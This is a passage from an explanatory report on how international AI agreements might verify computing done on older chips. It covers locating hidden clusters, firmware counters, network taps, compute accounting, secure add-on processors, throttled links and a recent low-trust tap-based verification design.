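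Whistleblowers, interviews and spies work as well for old chips as for new ones, and governments could start using them with little preparation. Baker and colleagues are unsure how effective they would be. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people lie. A small cluster would be harder to find than a large one through its power use, and also through people, because it probably needs fewer staff. Intelligence agencies can act without the other side's consent, but outsiders may find it hard to check their reports. Aarne and Petrie expect the agencies to watch for AI researchers whose behaviour changes suddenly, factories that may have been converted into data centres, and apparent front companies.

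Nuclear inspections offer some evidence of how such searches turn out. Baker found four countries in which the IAEA had investigated sites that proved to be undeclared nuclear facilities: Syria, North Korea, Iran and Iraq. The agency's ordinary procedures did not start any of these investigations. The first three began mainly or entirely because of tips from national intelligence agencies, and in Iraq the agency had exceptional powers from the UN Security Council after the Gulf War. By contrast, Baker found no case in which a state had tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a declared site under the agency's standard safeguards.

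The failures led to reforms. Under the older agreements, the IAEA could in practice demand a special inspection only if it already had credible evidence of a violation, and it rarely demanded one. Later agreements made it much easier for inspectors to visit suspicious places, and Baker knows of no major failure under them. The weapons programmes that the older system missed were discovered, or ended, before they produced a bomb. A similar search for AI chips would be harder in one respect, because uranium enrichment scatters particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, and Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI.

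Because large sites are much easier to find, the commentary on the draft treaty suggests that states could declare and consolidate their chips in stages. They might have ten days for data centres with more than 100,000 H100s, another 30 days for those with more than 10,000, and longer for smaller ones. Intelligence agencies could improve their methods in the meantime, but owners of small clusters would also have more time to hide their chips.

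## Proposals to monitor old chips without built-in features

Once inspectors have found an old chip, they still need to know what it is computing. Many old chips lack the hardware security features that Shavit's logging depends on, but several authors think a Verifier could still monitor them by changing their firmware or adding equipment around them. These proposals don't help with chips in unknown locations.

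### Firmware alone

A chipmaker can prepare new firmware in about one to two months. Adding a small controller to a circuit board takes a few months, and changing the chip itself takes more than two years. A feature that NVIDIA began designing into its chips in 2026 could therefore reach the market in 2028 at the earliest. Of these options, only firmware can reach chips already in use without anyone touching the hardware.

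Some chips already collect figures that a Verifier would want. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assesses 20 proposed mechanisms and notes that the H100 has counters for its operations, memory accesses, power use and traffic with other chips. Reporting these figures would be the cheapest way to meter a chip. However, engineers built the counters for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari considers them useful for regulating cooperative companies but the weakest metering design against an adversary.

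A state that controls a chip may be able to load altered firmware that reports whatever the state wants. Chips that start only with approved firmware should prevent this, but such protections have often failed. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Shavit's remedy is to join an old chip to a host CPU, but the CPU's security may fail too.

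Chipmakers can fix some flaws with an update, but usually not flaws in the circuits or in firmware stored in read-only memory. Baker and colleagues therefore say that a Verifier who relies on built-in features may have to require owners to replace insecure chips. By one estimate, NVIDIA shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023 alone. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

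### Recording traffic between chips

The alternative is to leave the old chip unchanged and add separate devices used only for verification. Both sides could agree on a simple, open design, scan the devices and take apart a random sample. Baker and colleagues expect these devices to be easier to secure than AI chips because the devices' designers can put security ahead of speed and choose trusted suppliers.

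One such device is a network tap, which copies data passing along a link. Baker and colleagues sketch the following procedure:

1. The Verifier puts taps on a cluster's links, and inspectors look for other ways to move data in or out.
2. The taps record random samples of the traffic, including kernels, the small programs that tell AI chips what to calculate.
3. Computers that both sides have secured re-run some of the kernels to check that the chips' instructions mean what the Verifier thinks they mean.
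4. The same computers compare the samples with the Prover's declared code and data, to check that the cluster did the declared work and nothing else.

The taps have to sample the traffic because a link carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. The fourth step is an unsolved research problem. Software might predict the traffic that the declared code should produce, or try to reconstruct the code from the traffic. Both methods need readable data, so the Prover would have to leave the traffic unencrypted or share the keys with the secured computers.

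Whether taps can be retrofitted depends on where they go. Engineers could add them to the links between servers, which use fairly open, modular equipment. Inside a server, chips exchange data about ten times faster over proprietary links, and each chip shares a package with its memory. Tapping those connections would mean redesigning or modifying some of the most advanced parts of the system. Taps between servers miss everything that happens inside each server. Baker and colleagues think they may be more useful for supporting other checks than as an independent guarantee.

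### Adding up the computation

A Verifier could measure how much work the chips do, rather than look at the data, and ask the Prover to account for it. The Prover would declare every job, and trusted machines would re-run random samples to confirm that the jobs were real. For training, this is the transcript check from Shavit's scheme. For a finished model answering users' questions, the machines would re-run a sample of those questions. Power meters or other analog sensors would show how long the chips had been active, or help estimate how many operations they had performed. The Prover would have to explain any large gap between the declared work and the measured total.

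In the simplest version, the Verifier counts the days that chips were active and works out how many of them the declared work explains:

$$N = \frac{D}{a\,\eta}$$

where $N$ is the number of chip-days explained, $D$ is the number of operations in the declared work, $a$ is the number of FLOP a chip can perform in a day at full speed, and $\eta$ is the fraction of full speed that the Verifier thinks an efficient user would reach.

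Choosing $\eta$ is difficult because a chip's useful output can range from under 1% to around 90% of its maximum. Suppose a Prover runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 300,000 chip-days, and declares a training run of $10^{25}$ FLOP. If the Verifier assumes the chips ran at 40% of full speed, the run accounts for about 289,000 chip-days, or 96% of the total. But if the Prover actually reached 50%, it needed only about 231,000, and the remaining 69,000 could have performed about $3\times10^{24}$ hidden operations, slightly more than PaLM's training took. The Verifier could guard against this by assuming 50%, but then an honest Prover running at 40% couldn't account for almost a quarter of its chip-days. Baker and colleagues suggest helping honest Provers reach the assumed efficiency, with compensation if necessary.

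Estimating operations directly from power use has other complications. The energy an operation needs depends on the type of work and the chip's speed and temperature. Chips also repeat some calculations during training to save memory. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a company declares a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP, but its chips perform $1.5\times10^{25}$. A cheating Prover could claim that its hidden work was this kind of repetition. A Verifier could instead compare power use over time with the pattern expected from the declared job, but nobody knows how easily a Prover could imitate that pattern.

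Cheats could also inflate the declared work by submitting the same job twice, or by adding calculations that the chips never performed to the code. Baker and colleagues propose checks for duplicates and for useless code, and consider checking for useless code harder.

Engineers can retrofit all these sensors, but more precise measurements cost more. A few standard meters can measure a whole data centre's power use, but their readings include cooling and other equipment. Measuring each chip may require changes to the server and millions of devices. Ansari rates power monitoring as ready for detecting large amounts of computing, but it cannot by itself distinguish AI training from other heavy computing. No published study gives its false-alarm rate.

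Measurement error on known chips has much the same effect as a stock of untracked chips. If a Verifier can account for only 95% of the work done by 100,000 H100s, the remaining work equals the output of 5,000 H100s, which could perform about $1.6\times10^{26}$ FLOP in a year at full speed. The Verifier should add this unexplained computing power to that of any untracked chips when estimating the smallest detectable run. Baker and colleagues therefore expect external monitoring to work best when a small amount of undeclared computing is tolerable, probably early in an agreement, before better algorithms make small amounts more dangerous.

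### Adding a secure processor

Aarne and Petrie describe tamper-resistant processors, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), that would do more than a sensor. In the version Scher and Thiergart consider most promising for old chips, engineers would enclose the processor and the AI chip in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could save copies of the AI chip's memory, providing the weight snapshots that an old chip cannot log securely itself. It could also control which other chips the AI chip communicates with.

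Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test one such device in under two years and then retrofit it. For a version that only reports a chip's location, they allow one to two years for development and another year for production and installation. The extra processor could be much simpler than an AI chip, which would make it easier to secure and quicker to produce. They estimate two to five years for FlexHEGs that monitor a chip's work.

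Ansari is more cautious and classes FlexHEG metering as still needing research. Routing all of a chip's traffic through the added processor may slow the chip down, and nobody has published an estimate of how much. Baker and colleagues also warn that the strongest designs would require new hardware around the chip. The estimate of under two years is therefore more plausible for a device that reports location than for one that analyzes everything the chip does.

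A FlexHEG could stop a known chip from disappearing later, but it cannot reveal one that is already hidden. Its processor would exchange signals with servers around the world and estimate its location from how long the servers took to reply. It could also keep enforcing the rules if someone moved the chip, as long as its security held.

### Slowing the links between groups of chips

Scher and Thiergart also propose a method that requires no access to the Prover's code. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. A group could still run a finished model, but the groups could not easily train a large one together.

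They illustrate this with Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. When training is split across groups in the usual way, each group calculates an adjustment for every weight and exchanges the results with the others. At 16 bits per adjustment, that is about 810 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. A group that only reads and writes text needs about 85 kilobytes a second, roughly 1.5 million times less.

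Newer training methods narrow this gap. Groups can train separately for about 100 steps before exchanging results, and they can compress what they send about a hundredfold. Scher and Thiergart assume that both savings can be combined, which lowers the required speed to about 13 megabytes a second. They suggest a limit of one megabit (125 kilobytes) a second, which would still be about 100 times too slow for training.

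At that speed, loading the model onto a group would take 75 days. The equipment would therefore need a switch that allowed fast transfers from time to time, perhaps every 48 hours. A cheat could exchange training results during these periods, but each group would have done about 28,000 training steps since the last exchange. In the small-scale experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite, groups trained separately for at most 500 steps at a time.

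Data-centre operators could apply these limits to old chips by changing the network equipment, which Scher and Thiergart think would take less than two years. Inspectors and cameras would check the cables and switches. Each group of chips might also need a metal enclosure to block radio signals, because a hidden device as fast as a 5G phone could carry enough data for some forms of distributed training. The limits might prevent the chips from producing images or video. A government that left the agreement could also quickly restore the fast links.

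The usefulness of this method depends on the size of the training run that the Verifier wants to prevent. At full speed, a single group of 128 H100s could reach MIRI's proposed limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP in about 90 days without communicating with any other group. It would need about 25 years to reach $10^{26}$ FLOP. The method also becomes weaker if developers spend most of a run's computation on generating training data with models, since each group can do that work separately.

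### What existing hardware can support

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) find that states could already verify some agreements with existing hardware, such as agreements to pool AI resources for a shared project. States could also verify agreements to share chips or knowledge, if the sender accepted some risk of misuse. They cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, which include Shavit's limits on training. Harack and colleagues expect this to become possible within five years if governments make a serious effort, including building a neutral data centre to run the checks.

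One of its two technical routes relies on confidential computing, a feature of some recent AI chips that can run an agreed test on private data and reveal only the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy-technology organisation, to run confidential safety evaluations. The partners were cooperating, so the pilot is little evidence of how the feature would hold up against a state that owned the chips. The other route puts the verification hardware in the network, where it could also cover chips without that feature. Harack and colleagues think developers could design, build and deploy external devices in as little as several months, while new features inside chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the stock. They leave negotiators to decide whether an agreement should cover old chips at all. Exempting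 less powerful hardware would make an agreement much easier to implement but would at first leave a significant share of AI work unregulated.

Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026) gives a more detailed design for the network route. The design puts taps on the links between a group of a few hundred chips and the outside world, but not on the much faster links inside the group. The taps send the Verifier only hashes, and the Prover keeps the data. Later, the Verifier picks some hashes at random, and the Prover must enter the matching data into an isolated set of computers inside the same data centre. At least three separate systems, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, re-run the work and release a result only if they agree.

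So neither side has to trust the other's chips. Cankaya considers this essential because nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both rivals could trust, but succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. Sampling also limits how much checking is needed. If 3,000 random checks find no problem, the Verifier can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of the records are false, however many records there are. Cankaya wants the system to be deployable within weeks or months using existing types of components, and to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, ideally under 1%.

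The design is better suited to monitoring the use of finished models than to monitoring training, which Shavit most wants to check. For training, the taps would have to surround the whole cluster or handle the much faster internal links. Cankaya suggests starting by monitoring the use of finished models and auditing newly trained ones afterwards.

Developers have begun testing parts of such a system. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is studying whether taps can split high-speed optical signals without disrupting them. It has also run early experiments on filling a machine's memory with random data and then checking that the data are still there, which would leave no room for a hidden model. Cankaya has written software that lets a re-run of a small language model's calculations match the original bit for bit. Hausenloy and Li have built an AI inspector that uses measurements such as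 power and memory use to tell training from other work and estimate a model's size. Cankaya lists many unsolved problems in combining these components, including how to stop a Prover from sending data around the taps. In April 2026, Ansari found that in the wider field, the mechanisms treaties need most are also the least mature.

A reader of Cankaya's draft objected that a government working with its companies could defeat the design by building a data centre the Verifier did not know about. Cankaya agreed that tracking chips was a very important problem that had to be solved first, and said the solutions seemed more political than technical.
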